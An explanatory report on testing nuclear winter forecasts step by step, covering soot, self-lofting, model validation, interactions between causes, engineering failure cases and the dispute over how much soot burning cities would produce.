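# Testing catastrophe models link by link: nuclear winter and the interactions that separate tests miss

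## Why can the forecast of nuclear winter not be tested as a whole?

Nuclear winter is a predicted cooling of the Earth's surface after a nuclear war. Bombs on cities and industrial areas would start very large fires. If enough smoke from the fires rose high enough, it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists first worked out this forecast in the early 1980s, and they still disagree about parts of it. Testing the whole forecast would take a nuclear war, so researchers instead compare its steps with measurements, one or a few at a time.

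In this report, the chain is the whole sequence from war to hunger, and a link is one step in it. A link test compares the model of one link with measurements, while the modeller leaves out the other links or prescribes their outputs. An end-to-end test would compare the final prediction for the whole chain with the actual outcome.

### From detonation to hunger

The chain starts with decisions about how many weapons to fire and at what targets. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, gives four scenarios: 2,000 warheads between major powers, 400 warheads, 150 between regional powers, and a single detonation. Such scenarios are based on military doctrine, estimates of stockpiles and some old data on weapon effects, and no instrument can measure what a government at war would do.

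The next link is fire. The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast can put out the flames or leave smouldering rubble from which larger fires start. If there is enough fuel, separate fires may merge into a firestorm with a strong column of rising air. The evidence comes from wildfires, fire models and past city fires, though the National Academies committee warned that the city fires may be poor guides because building materials and fire standards have changed.

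Burning material gives off two sorts of carbon particle that matter for the rest of the forecast. Soot, or black carbon, comes from open flames and consists of tiny solid spheres, much like graphite, stuck together in chains. It absorbs light strongly. Organic carbon absorbs light only weakly. It includes the oily droplets in the pale smoke of a smouldering fire, makes up most wildfire smoke and often coats soot. In *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990) collected laboratory measurements of how much soot a kilogram of fuel yields. Small, well-ventilated stacks of wood turned up to 0.4 percent of their mass into soot, while larger stacks of about 100 kilograms, with less air, reached 3 percent. They chose 1 percent for burning cities, which required a judgement about which stack a city resembles.

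Hot air carries the smoke upwards, and rain that forms in the same column washes some of it out. Most of the rest stops in the troposphere, the layer where weather happens and where particles last days or weeks. The air in the stratosphere, the layer above, gets warmer with height, so it hardly mixes up and down. No rain washes particles out there, and they can stay for years. Simulations of city-sized fires, which Turco and colleagues reviewed in 1990, put perhaps a tenth of the smoke straight into the lower stratosphere. More can get there by self-lofting, in which sunlight heats the soot, the soot heats the air around it, and the warmed air rises and takes the soot along. Some recent wildfires have pushed smoke into the stratosphere, and researchers can use them to test this link as natural experiments, meaning events that nobody arranged but that can test a model. Researchers still dispute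 whether burning cities would do the same on a large scale.

Winds then spread the smoke around the globe as it slowly falls. Researchers describe the pace by the e-folding lifetime, the time it takes for the amount aloft to drop to about 37 percent (1/e) of its starting value. With a starting mass M₀ and a lifetime T, the mass left after a time t is M₀·e^(−t/T). *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a lifetime of 7 years for a simulated 5 teragrams (Tg) of soot, or 5 million tonnes. By that formula, about 14 percent would still be aloft after 14 years. Researchers can observe such a decline only in volcanic particles and wildfire smoke.

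The amount of sunlight the smoke blocks depends on its optical depth. A layer of optical depth d lets through a fraction e^(−d) of the direct beam: 37 percent at a depth of 1, 14 percent at 2, and 5 percent at 3. The depth grows with the mass of soot above each square metre and with the amount of light each gram blocks, which laboratories can measure. A small mass of soot per square metre can block much of the light, and 150 Tg spread evenly over the Earth is only about 0.3 grams per square metre. Each further increase in depth blocks less additional light, so going from a depth of 3 to 4 removes only about 3 more percent of the original beam.

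With less sunlight, the land cools quickly and the ocean slowly, and the cooling slows evaporation and rainfall. The National Academies committee estimated that the first disruptions of rainfall would come at 10 to 14 days. Volcanic eruptions are the main natural experiments for these effects because they also put particles in the stratosphere. They are only partly comparable, since volcanic particles mostly scatter light, while soot absorbs it.

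The smoke also heats the stratosphere and, together with nitrogen oxides from the explosions, destroys ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Thick smoke blocks ultraviolet light too, so the extra ultraviolet reaches the surface only after enough smoke has cleared. Researchers study this link with chemistry models and measurements of the ozone layer.

Crops would face cold and dim light together, and drought in some places. Agronomists can draw on field records and crop models, but the National Academies committee found few models of abrupt cooling compared with the many studies of warming, and it cautioned against simply reversing the warming results. Whether bad harvests become famine depends on food stocks, trade and how people behave. The evidence for this last link is economic, and it is about as weak as the evidence for the first.

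Most climate modellers start their simulations with the smoke already in the atmosphere. They specify its amount, kind and height, for instance 150 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere, and call this input the source term. Such a simulation can show how that much smoke would affect the climate, but it does not test whether burning cities would produce it.

### Four decades of argument

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war could set forests alight and fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke. A year later Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, who became known by their initials as TTAPS, turned to cities, whose fires would produce more soot. In *Nuclear winter* (1983) they calculated that for many exchanges of several thousand megatons, average light would fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They called the results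 "necessarily imprecise". Their model represented the middle of a continent as a single column of air, with no winds and no ocean. In the same year the Soviet scientists Aleksandrov and Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model with two vertical levels, crude by later standards, and also found land temperatures far below freezing.

The TTAPS team had taken its models from work on volcanoes, which allowed an early link test. In *Nuclear Winter*, a magazine article for the general public, Sagan (1983) recounted how he and his colleagues first calculated the global cooling after a major eruption and found good agreement with measurements. This was a real test, but only of the step from particles aloft to temperature. Eruptions had generally cooled the globe by a fraction of a degree, whereas the forecast for a nuclear war was a cooling of tens of degrees, far outside the range in which anyone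 had compared the model with measurements.

Some critics were hostile to the forecast. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes the long feud between Sagan and Edward Teller, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Teller thought there were too many uncertainties to know whether the climate would cool. Ross explains the split largely by institutional interest, with universities and civilian agencies on one side and weapons laboratories on the other. Institutional interest may well explain who doubted what, but it doesn't show which calculation was right, and Ross grants that criticism of the civilian scientists is not always dubious. National and international assessments in the later 1980s moderated the most extreme temperature estimates but kept the general conclusion. By 1990 Turco and colleagues expected average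 midsummer cooling of 10 to 20 °C over land in northern mid-latitudes, compared with 10 to 25 °C in their first estimate.

Little research was done on nuclear winter for well over a decade after the Cold War. It resumed in 2007, when Robock and others simulated ten years of climate. Their model had a full ocean and an atmosphere reaching up to 80 kilometres, whereas a three-dimensional simulation from 1985 that included the lofting of smoke covered 40 days and stopped at 32 kilometres. In the longer runs, the smoke heated up, rose and stayed in the atmosphere for years. The new runs also covered smaller wars. For a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs and 5 Tg of soot, Robock and colleagues report a global average cooling of more than 1 °C. According to Ross, scientists at the weapons laboratories also returned to the question from about 2017 and again stressed the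 uncertainties.

The National Academies' review, published on 25 June 2025, follows the causal pathway through six stages, from the use of weapons to effects on society, and lists what researchers do not know at each stage. The committee left out radioactive fallout, ran no models of its own and did not connect its four scenarios to outcomes, so its report is not a new forecast for or against nuclear winter. It judged knowledge of climate dynamics "relatively robust" but found that weapons use, fires, ecosystems and society are much less well understood. It also found that researchers had not tested the models comprehensively enough, and proposed a set of organised comparisons between them.

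### What an end-to-end test would take

The most obvious obstacle to testing the whole forecast is that no one may burn a hundred cities as an experiment. History provides no comparable case. Nuclear weapons have destroyed only two cities, both in 1945, and even if smoke from Hiroshima reached the stratosphere, as Robock and colleagues maintain, one or two cities are far fewer than the hundreds in the scenarios.

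Even a nuclear war would be a poor test of the forecast. If the land cooled less than predicted, the fault might lie with the source term or with the climate model, and the temperature alone could not settle which. Someone would also have to measure how much soot had gone up and how high, amid the wreckage. One war would test only one scenario in one season, leaving the others untested. Robock and colleagues also credit awareness of nuclear winter with keeping nuclear states from using their weapons so far. That is a bold claim, since states have had other reasons for restraint, but to the extent that it is true, the forecast helps prevent the war that would test it.

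Natural events sometimes test several links together. In a February 1985 interview, Ronald Reagan recalled the nineteenth-century "year in which there was no summer", when a volcano brought snow in July, and wondered what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. He was reasoning from a partial test of the chain, covering the links from particles to weather. The eruption involved no burning cities and hardly any soot, so it did not test the first half of the chain.

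### Verification, validation and confirmation

When a link passes its test, modellers usually call the result "validation", but they use the word inconsistently. Rykiel (1996) noted in *Testing ecological models* that the literature sometimes treats validation as essential and sometimes as impossible. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known argument that it is impossible. They had in mind models of groundwater and rock chemistry, like those US agencies relied on to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

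In their usage, to verify a model is to show that it is true. That is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof, where nothing outside the description can affect the result. In their example, someone promises to stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false. Models of nature are open in the same way, since the modeller never has all the inputs, averages over processes too small for the grid, and relies on measurements that contain assumptions of their own. To validate a model, strictly speaking, is to find no detectable flaw or contradiction in it. A computer code can pass that test and still give a wrong answer when a modeller enters a wrong guess about the fuel in a city.

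That leaves confirmation, which means agreement between prediction and observation. Oreskes and colleagues include laboratory tests, field tests and natural analogues, so every link test of nuclear winter counts as confirmation. Confirmation is always partial, because if the thermometer shows the value a model predicted, the model may still be wrong and a different model could have given the same value. Many and varied agreements make it more probable, but never certain, that the model is sound. The record of past forecasts gives this caution some support, as Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that went back to earlier forecasts and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

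Errors can also cancel, often without anyone being able to tell. This may have happened in forecasts of nuclear winter. Between 1983 and 1990, Turco and colleagues learned of estimates for construction lumber that were a half to a third of the earliest ones. They also raised the soot yield of fuel five- or sixfold and cut the share of soot that rain would remove at once from 25–50 percent to at most 10–25 percent. The predicted cooling barely changed, and they explained that the many adjustments had largely offset one another. The result may not be very sensitive to these numbers, which would be reassuring, but its stability under such large changes is not evidence that the forecast is correct.

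When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in any of the assumptions behind it. For this reason the hydrologist C. F. Tsang, whom Oreskes and colleagues cite, proposed that modellers always evaluate a model step by step. This would be a good argument for link tests even if the whole forecast could be tested. A test of how rain removes soot, for example, can show that the model gets that step wrong.

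Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that even "confirmation" invites it. Modellers already know that their models are false in many details, so confirming "the model" makes little sense. A user who believes a model is confirmed may also trust results that the evidence did not test. Parker would instead test the narrower hypothesis that a model is adequate for a stated purpose. Under the stricter of her two definitions, a model is adequate if it is very likely to achieve the purpose in a given type of use, which includes who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. When a direct test is impossible or unwelcome (her example is a breach at a nuclear reactor), the evaluator can look at how modellers built the model, how its components perform and how it performs in other situations. A model of drifting radioactive material that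 works over simple terrain gains only weak support for use over complex terrain.

Applied to nuclear winter, the proposal breaks one unanswerable question into several that differ in difficulty. A model might be adequate for showing that 150 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere would bring frost in summer, but useless for predicting a particular country's wheat harvest in the second year. It might also be adequate for showing that a regional war could cause serious crop losses without being adequate for estimating how likely they are. Parker recommends moving to an easier purpose in this way when the evidence doesn't show that a model is adequate for the harder one. She concedes that evaluators may sometimes remain unsure whether a model is adequate for any purpose they care about, and calls this "an unfortunate epistemic reality".

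Her view also implies that link tests are harder to interpret. Other components may reliably offset a large error in one component or amplify a small one, so the size of an error alone does not show whether it counts against the model. Engineers sometimes require in advance that a component stay within, say, 5 percent of the measured values. To set such a limit for the soot yield of a burning city, a modeller would first have to know how much rain, self-lofting and sunlight offset or amplify the error.

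## When do tests of the separate links fail to test the chain?

Even if researchers had tested the models of every link from war to hunger and found them all accurate, the forecast for the whole chain could still be badly wrong. Writing the chain as a formula shows how.

Each link is a function from an input to an output. In a shortened chain, f₁ might give the stratospheric smoke from burning fuel, f₂ the cooling from that smoke, and f₃ the harvest under that cooling. For an amount of fuel x, the harvest is f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). Nobody knows these functions exactly, so a modeller replaces them with models m₁, m₂ and m₃, and the forecast becomes m₃(m₂(m₁(x))). When the climate model passes a link test, m₂(s) is close to f₂(s) for the tested amounts of smoke s.

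Such tests make the forecast trustworthy only if five conditions hold. First, the amount of smoke that the smoke model predicts must lie within the climate model's tested range, meaning the conditions under which someone has compared the model with measurements. Second, no other property of the smoke can affect the cooling, because f₂ takes only the amount of smoke as input. Third, the cooling and the harvest must not act back on the smoke, because f₁ takes only fuel as input. Fourth, no further process can come between the three functions or affect the harvest from outside. If every model were exact, these four conditions would guarantee an exact forecast. Real models are always somewhat off, so the fifth condition is that their errors do not have a common cause that pushes them all the same way.

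### How each condition can fail

The tested range is the easiest condition to understand. A rubber band may stretch one centimetre for every 100 grams hung from it, and anyone who tries weights up to 500 grams will find that this rule works very well. But the band snaps at two kilograms. The earlier measurements showed no sign of this, and more measurements below 500 grams would only have increased the misplaced confidence in the rule.

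Each link must also pass on everything the next link needs. A climate model might give a crop model only the average temperature of each month. Even if both models are excellent, a mild monthly average won't show a single night of frost that can kill the crop. Similarly, a smoke model that passes on "5 Tg of soot" without a height leaves out whether the soot could be gone in a week or stay up for years.

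The formula runs in one direction, so it cannot represent feedback, in which a later link affects an earlier one. Self-lofting is one example. A modeller who fixes the smoke's height before calculating how much sunlight it absorbs will get the height wrong, because the absorbed sunlight lifts the smoke further. Modellers usually address this by putting both processes into one model that recalculates them together at every time step. The pair then counts as a single link, and testing it requires measurements of smoke that is absorbing sunlight and rising at the same time.

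The chain may also be missing a link. A chain that runs from smoke to cold to crops leaves out the loss of fertiliser when war stops the factories and ships that supply it. Even if every model in that chain were perfect, the predicted harvest would be too large.

Errors in separate links can have a common source. If someone overestimates the fuel in a modern city by 50%, the soot model predicts too much soot, and the model of the rising column uses too much heat and puts the soot too high. Both models would still pass laboratory tests, because there the experimenter weighs the fuel. Independent errors would partly cancel along the chain, but these two both make the forecast colder.

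A better test of a single link can widen a range that is too narrow, but it helps much less with the other failures, which arise from how the links fit together.

### Measuring an interaction

The missing fertiliser raises a question that neither a test of cold nor a test of poor soil can answer: what happens to a crop that suffers both? In 1993 Stein and Alpert proposed a way of answering such questions with simulations, called factor separation. It takes four runs: one with neither cause (F₀), one with each cause alone (F₁ and F₂) and one with both (F₁₂). The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for:

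interaction = F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂ + F₀

Here is an invented example for a field that yields 100 units in a normal year.

| Run | Yield |
|---|---|
| Neither stress (F₀) | 100 |
| Cold only (F₁) | 80 |
| No fertiliser only (F₂) | 85 |
| Both (F₁₂) | 50 |

Cold alone lowers the yield from 100 units to 80, and lack of fertiliser alone lowers it to 85. Someone who had tested only the separate stresses would add the losses of 20 and 15 and predict a yield of 65 under both. The actual yield is 50, so the interaction is 50 − 80 − 85 + 100 = −15.

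According to the book *Factor Separation in the Atmosphere*, a common way to judge a factor's contribution is to compare a full control run with a run in which that factor is switched off. In the example, removing the cold from the doubly stressed field raises the yield from 50 to 85, and restoring the fertiliser instead raises it from 50 to 80. The gains, 35 and 30, add up to 65, although the two stresses together lower the yield by only 50. The extra 15 is the interaction, which is counted in both gains.

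The share of each cause also depends on where the comparison starts. *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations* (Lunt, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) discusses this for the Pliocene, a warm period about 3 million years ago, when the oceans were some 2.5 to 3.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. A modeller who wants to know how much of the warmth came from carbon dioxide and how much from smaller ice sheets can change one and then the other, but the answer will generally depend on the order. In the invented field, the loss from cold is 20 if the cold comes first and 35 if it comes after the fertiliser has run out. An earlier method by Lunt and others averages the results from the two orders, which attributes 27.5 to the cold and 22.5 to the lack of fertiliser. This is a fair way to divide a past loss, but it absorbs the interaction into the two shares, and a forecaster who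 has only the separate tests needs to know the interaction itself.

The size of the interaction also depends on the choice of scale. The formula above adds the losses, which predicts a joint yield of 65 and leaves 15 units of loss unexplained. Cold alone leaves 80 percent of the yield and missing fertiliser alone leaves 85 percent, so if each stress removes a fraction of whatever remains, one should multiply. The prediction is then 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, or 68 units, and the unexplained loss is 18. Adding makes sense if the cold ruins one plot and the poor soil another, whereas multiplying makes sense if the cold kills some of the plants and the survivors then grow poorly. The choice can even change the sign of the interaction. If the joint yield had been 66, adding would show the two stresses slightly weakening each other, while multiplying would show them slightly reinforcing each other. A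 finding that two causes "do not interact" therefore means little unless the scale is known.

A more serious limit is that four runs of a model measure only the interaction in the model. If a crop model multiplies a temperature factor by a fertiliser factor, it will give 68 for the doubly stressed field, whatever real plants do. To measure the interaction in real plants, someone has to grow all four plots. Agriculture was one of the first fields to use such designs, in the 1920s. Modellers can also check a simulated on-off comparison against a natural experiment, as they did for water vapour after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991.

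### Too many combinations

Suppose we divide the nuclear winter chain into eight links: weapons use, fire, soot production, the rise of the smoke, its time aloft, cooling, harvests and hunger. Testing each link alone takes eight tests, and there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of links. If each link can be either undisturbed or disturbed, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and 219 of them involve three or more disturbed links.

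Tests of pairs cannot replace those 219. Factor separation extends to three causes, with the formula

F₁₂₃ − (F₁₂ + F₁₃ + F₂₃) + (F₁ + F₂ + F₃) − F₀

and the result can be large even if every pair of causes adds up neatly. Computing the interaction among three causes takes eight runs, and each further cause doubles the number.

The count of 256 combinations is also low, because a disturbance is rarely just on or off. With three strengths for each link, there would be 6,561. Lunt and colleagues limit their analysis to two values per variable because more values require more computing. Statisticians have designs that need only some of the combinations, but these generally assume that interactions among many causes are small, which is in doubt here. A computer could still complete 256 runs of a modest model, but nobody can choose the mixture of fuel, wind and sunlight in a real burning city.

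### Two spacecraft

Engineers face the same difficulty, but they can often trace a failure afterwards in more detail than climate scientists could hope for. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement.

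The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, and launch teams had used the feature once, in 1989. On Ariane 5 the alignment code served no purpose but still ran. The new rocket gained horizontal speed five times faster, and a number related to that speed grew too big for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The unit shut down. The backup, an identical unit running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

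The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's trajectory. Engineers also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but they replaced the two real units with software stand-ins, partly because the units counted as fully qualified on their own. The board found the engineers' reasons technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that the unit's own qualification, or its record on Ariane 4, had validated it for the new system. In terms of the five conditions, the tests covered the wrong range and the two units shared an error, so the backup gave no protection.

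This is weaker evidence against link tests than it first appears, because the board concluded that a ground test of the unit alone, with simulated signals from the planned flight, would have exposed the fault.

The Mars Climate Orbiter is a better example of parts that fail when combined. NASA lost contact with the weather satellite on 23 September 1999 as it was entering orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) gives the root cause as a mix-up of units. Small thrusters fired now and then to remove momentum that had built up in the spacecraft's flywheels, and a program on the ground reported the push from each firing in pound-seconds. The figures were correct, but they were passed on without their unit. The navigation software treated them as newton-seconds, as the written specification required, and so underestimated every push by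 a factor of 4.45.

The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on a lopsided solar panel. Engineers had planned to turn the craft over every day to cancel this effect, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The small errors accumulated over nine months. The orbiter should have passed 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest approach, but later calculations put it at 57 kilometres, below the lowest survivable height of 80.

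Frequent firings with the right units would have caused no such error. If the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of firings, the wrong units with the expected number of firings would have put the craft only about 12 to 17 kilometres too low, and it would probably have survived. Almost all the loss of height would then have come from the interaction between the wrong units and the frequent firings. The investigators found no sign of a proper end-to-end test of the ground software. They did find that the data had looked wrong within about a week of the navigators first using the files in April 1999. The spacecraft also computed its own velocity changes and sent them to Earth, and an early comparison of those figures with the tracking data might have revealed the mistake.

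### Unforeseeable interactions and weak ones

Inquiries usually follow failures, so these cases show that well-tested parts can fail together, but not how often they do. The Ariane board pointed out that reviews in such a programme catch thousands of problems. The sociologist Charles Perrow complains in *Accidents, Normal* that if conditions A and B are present after an accident, investigators blame them, and nobody looks at the plants that had A and B and no accident.

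Perrow is nevertheless the best-known pessimist about such systems. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. He counts four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any of them separately, but the combination produced correct yet misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. According to Perrow, this kind of accident is bound to happen eventually if a system's parts interact in too many ways for anyone to foresee all the combinations and the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack or chance to intervene. He thinks some systems with these properties and great destructive potential should be abandoned or thoroughly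 redesigned.

If he is right, for some systems no list of pairs to test will include the one that matters. But his theory is about systems that people design and run, in which small failures get past the safeguards. The atmosphere has no safeguards or operators, so his claim that accidents are inevitable doesn't apply to it. His account of what makes interactions hard to foresee fits better. It includes feedback loops, limited understanding and "common-mode" connections, in which one component affects several others at once. Soot is such a component, since it both dims the surface and heats the stratosphere.

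Perrow concedes that accidents of this type are rare and that single-component failures are far more common. He doesn't count Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle disaster or the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, as true system accidents. He adds that even a bad leak becomes a catastrophe only if the wind is wrong and people nearby haven't been warned. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but in each case some of the other conditions were absent. Leaving an interaction untested can therefore make a forecast too severe as well as too mild.

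The best defence of link tests comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts interact strongly inside subsystems and only weakly between them. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with well-insulated walls between the rooms and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in any one room are nearly equal after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is about equally warm. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, and one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature.

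The nuclear winter chain has some of this structure. Cities burn for hours or days, while smoke in the stratosphere stays for years. A climate modeller can therefore reasonably ignore the individual streets and work with the total amount, kind and height of the smoke. Links cannot be separated this way where self-lofting occurs. If they could be separated this way throughout the chain, only the seven pairs of neighbouring links would need joint tests, instead of all 28 pairs.

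Simon admitted that near decomposability is a strong property that very few imaginable systems have, but he thought that systems found in nature often have it. One of his own examples shows how a system can lose it. The molecules in a thin gas are nearly independent, but their interactions matter more as the gas gets denser. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an online essay on his work, similarly objects that non-linearity is a problem for the whole idea. If effects are not proportional to causes, connections that are negligible in a small disturbance may become important in a very large one, such as the smoke of a hundred cities. Simon's argument is therefore a good reason to trust link tests under conditions close to those tested, but a weaker reason to trust them in extreme cases.

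A failed test of one link can still refute a forecast that depends on it. A forecast of years of cooling requires soot to reach the stratosphere and remain there. If measurements showed that rain removes nearly all the soot from city fires of every relevant size, that forecast would be wrong, however good the climate and crop models were. The test would have to cover the right range, and researchers would also have to rule out other routes to the stratosphere, such as later self-lofting of soot the rain had missed. But they would not need to test 256 combinations. Similarly, if the Ariane engineers had fed the planned trajectory to the inertial unit on the ground and watched it shut down, they would have had enough reason to stop the launch.

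## How much soot would burning cities send into the stratosphere?

Researchers dispute the source term more than most parts of the forecast, although the arithmetic behind it is simple. If N bombs each set fire to an area A, then

soot = N × A × L × Q × S × R

L is the fuel load, the mass of burnable material per square metre of ground. Q is the fraction of that fuel that burns, S is the mass of soot produced per kilogram burned, and R is the fraction of the soot that remains after rain in the fire's own cloud has washed some out. The formula does not give the height of the smoke, which researchers have to assume or calculate with a model of the rising plume.

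### A war of a hundred small bombs

In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) applied a version of this formula to 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. One of their cases was the war between India and Pakistan mentioned earlier, with 50 such bombs on each country. They assumed each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima. They had no surveys of the fuel in such cities, so they estimated it from population, assuming 11 tonnes of burnable material per person. They got that figure by dividing all the wood, petroleum, plastic and roofing asphalt in the developed world around 1980 by its population.

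They assumed that the fires would consume all of this fuel, so Q is 1. To estimate the soot yield, they added up the soot from each material. Wood made up 83 percent of the fuel but only about 40 percent of the soot, because petroleum, plastics and asphalt give off much more smoke when they burn. A kilogram of the mixture produced about 20 grams of soot. With R at 0.8, about 16 grams would remain after rain removed the rest.

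| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel load in the target areas | 350 kg/m² | 280 kg/m² |
| Fuel burned per bomb (13 km²) | 4.6 Tg | 3.6 Tg |
| Soot per bomb after rain (16 g per kg) | 0.073 Tg | 0.058 Tg |
| Soot from 50 bombs | 3.6 Tg | 2.9 Tg |

The total is about 6.5 Tg. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) used a somewhat smaller amount, 5 Tg, to simulate the climate after this war in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. That mass is comparable to the 3.9 Tg of soot that all the world's wildfires emit in a year, by one estimate the National Academies committee cites. But most wildfire soot stays low and soon rains out, so the climate forecast depends on the soot's height at least as much as on its mass.

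Toon and colleagues did not expect fires of this size to push much smoke directly into the stratosphere. They spread the soot evenly through a layer of the upper troposphere, roughly 9 to 14 kilometres up, and called this a conservative choice. In the climate simulations, self-lofting then carried the soot into the stratosphere. The 5 Tg is therefore the amount of soot just below the stratosphere, and most of it rises into the stratosphere only if the climate model simulates self-lofting correctly.

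### Fuel load and soot yield

A fuel load of 350 kilograms per square metre is very high. A German fire chief estimated the load in the part of Hamburg that burned in 1943 at 156 kilograms. Surveyors who examined 35 residential buildings in Kanpur, India, in 1991 and 1992 found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. To reach 350 with similar housing, twelve-storey buildings would have to cover all the ground, leaving no streets. Shops, warehouses, vehicles and fuel depots would add to the load, but they would have to add a great deal to bring a less densely built city up to 350.

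Toon and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They estimated from figures on vehicles, solid waste and carbon dioxide emissions that a city dweller in a developing country might have a third to a half as much burnable material around them as one in the developed world. They left this correction out of their totals. Including it would lower their estimate of the soot from the war to between 2.1 and 3.3 Tg.

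The population method can also underestimate the amount of fuel. It gives an average of 120 kilograms per square metre for 50 densely populated targets in the United States, whereas a 1982 engineering study put the cores of typical American cities at 234 to 625. A later study of Washington, DC, described by the National Academies committee, found 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes of fuel per person, depending on land use. A later formula in Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* keeps the 11 tonnes per person and adds 8 kilograms per square metre everywhere, which hardly changes the result in a dense district.

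The soot yield is also uncertain. The committee points out that 20 grams per kilogram is about 40 times the average for forest fires and 2.6 times the 7.7 grams recently recommended for burning buildings. With 7.7 grams, the 6.5 Tg would fall to 2.5 Tg. But burning oil at sea after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill produced 39 to 53 grams per kilogram, so a district with large oil stores could exceed 20. No one knows how well measurements of small fires apply to a burning city. *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, a chapter in a 1980s international assessment, raised this doubt because most of the data came from small amounts of material under controlled laboratory conditions. Later measurements of burning buildings vary widely and also come mainly from experimental fires, often in enclosed spaces.

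To estimate how much smoke rain would remove, Toon and colleagues relied on forest-fire smoke that had reached the stratosphere with little sign of loss. They described their assumptions of small loss and complete burning of the fuel as upper limits. Even so, they thought the number and size of the weapons were probably larger sources of uncertainty than the fuel and smoke. That judgement has not held up well, since later researchers considered the same hundred bombs and reached the opposite conclusion.

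### Los Alamos and Livermore

In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the nuclear fireball, then the spread of the fire and the rise of its plume, and finally the global climate. They concluded that there would be no nuclear winter.

They assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, rather than using a measured soot yield. Any real fire produces far less, so the National Academies committee treats their amounts as upper bounds for the fuel they assumed. They compared a worst case in which the buildings did not turn to rubble with a more realistic case in which they did. The worst case produced 3.69 Tg of soot from a hundred cities, and its much fiercer fire and stronger plume carried more soot into the upper atmosphere.

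The figures of 3.69 Tg and 6.5 Tg are fairly close only because two very large differences, in fuel burned and in soot yield, offset each other. The fires in the 2007 calculation burn about 410 Tg of fuel. If carbon makes up half the mass of the fuel and all of it turns to soot, producing 3.69 Tg of soot takes only about 7 Tg of fuel. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, those 7 Tg would yield less than 0.2 Tg. The committee judged that with soot yields from real fires, the Los Alamos simulation would most likely have shown no effect distinguishable from natural climate variability.

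The two teams therefore disagree mainly about how much fuel would burn, by a factor of more than fifty. The Los Alamos team assumed only about 10 kilograms per square metre of ground and argued that firestorms like those in Hiroshima and Hamburg would not occur, because Indian and Pakistani cities consist largely of concrete. Toon and colleagues had already granted that tall buildings in such cities contain little wood. They replied, in effect, that the fuel is in the contents, since Indian offices hold about 19 kilograms per square metre of floor, much like British ones. A single storey of such offices covering half the ground would supply nearly 10 kilograms per square metre of ground, and three storeys of the Kanpur housing over the same area would supply 45. The fuel load in the centre of a large Indian city therefore seems to be more than 10 but less than 350 kilograms per square metre.

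Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos paper in 2019. Reisner and three colleagues replied in the same journal, keeping their assumption that all the carbon becomes soot. The exchange did not end the dispute. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the opposite conclusions to differences in the fuel load and in how each side puts the soot into its climate model. One side prescribes the soot's amount and height, while the other takes both from a simulated fire.

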